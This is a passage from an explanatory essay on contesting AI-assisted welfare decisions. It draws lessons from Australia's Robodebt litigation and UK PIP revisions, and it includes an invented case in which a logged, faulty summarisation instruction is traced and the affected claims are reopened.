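Some people challenged their debts and won. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt, and reached the same conclusion in later cases. The department did not appeal these rulings. The tribunal did not publish decisions or set precedents at that level, so other people could not rely on them, and the department kept using averaging. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government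 cancelled her debt before the judge could rule on averaging.

Another claimant, Deanna Amato, then brought a case. The government conceded it in November 2019, accepting that her debt had no lawful basis. By then the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal".

Individual appeals corrected individual debts but did not stop the scheme, because the department could lose one case, pay that person, and keep using the method on everyone else. An AI assistant with a faulty instruction could stay in use just as long for the same reason.

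A better rule would require the department to find the cause of the error whenever a challenge involving an assistant's output succeeds. If the cause was in the software, the department would have to search the log for other affected cases and reopen them. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that a credible second look needs accessible challenges, impartial review, and remedies that fix the rules as well as the outcomes. Open Rights Group has asked the Home Office to help asylum seekers already affected by its tools.

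In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can revise a Personal Independence Payment (PIP) decision at any time if it arose from an official error. A misleading summary generated by the department would probably count as one. After the High Court struck down a restriction on PIP mobility points for people with psychological distress, the department announced in 2018 that it would review about 1.6 million claims. Searching that many files is slow, but a log with version numbers would narrow the search to the claims affected by a particular AI instruction.

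### The end of the walking case

In the invented case, the official accepted "can walk 50 metres" and awarded 8 points. Suppose first that the claimant receives an ordinary decision letter giving the distance and the score. She can walk 50 metres, so the letter looks right to her. She does not know that pain could have changed the result, so she does not challenge it.

Now suppose the letter includes the summary of her file and tells her that an assistant wrote it. She sees that the summary leaves out half of what she wrote. Within the month, she asks for reconsideration and quotes the words "but with pain on most days" from page 37.

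A second official reads the file without the summary. The file does not record how far the claimant can walk before the pain becomes serious, so the official phones her. She explains that on four or five days a week she has to stop after about 15 metres. The official finds that on most days she cannot walk more than 20 metres to an acceptable standard, and awards 12 points. This moves her to the enhanced rate, which pays about £50 a week more, backdated to the start of her award.

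The official then opens the log, finds that version 14 of the instruction covered only distance and walking aids, and reports it. The department changes the instruction, tests the new version on old files, and searches the 3,000 claims summarised under version 14. In 240 of them, pain or frequency appears in the file but not in the summary. Officials decide those claims again from the original evidence. In 170 they reach the same result, often because the first official had read the file properly or the pain was slight. The other 70 claimants get a higher award, including some who had never asked for reconsideration.
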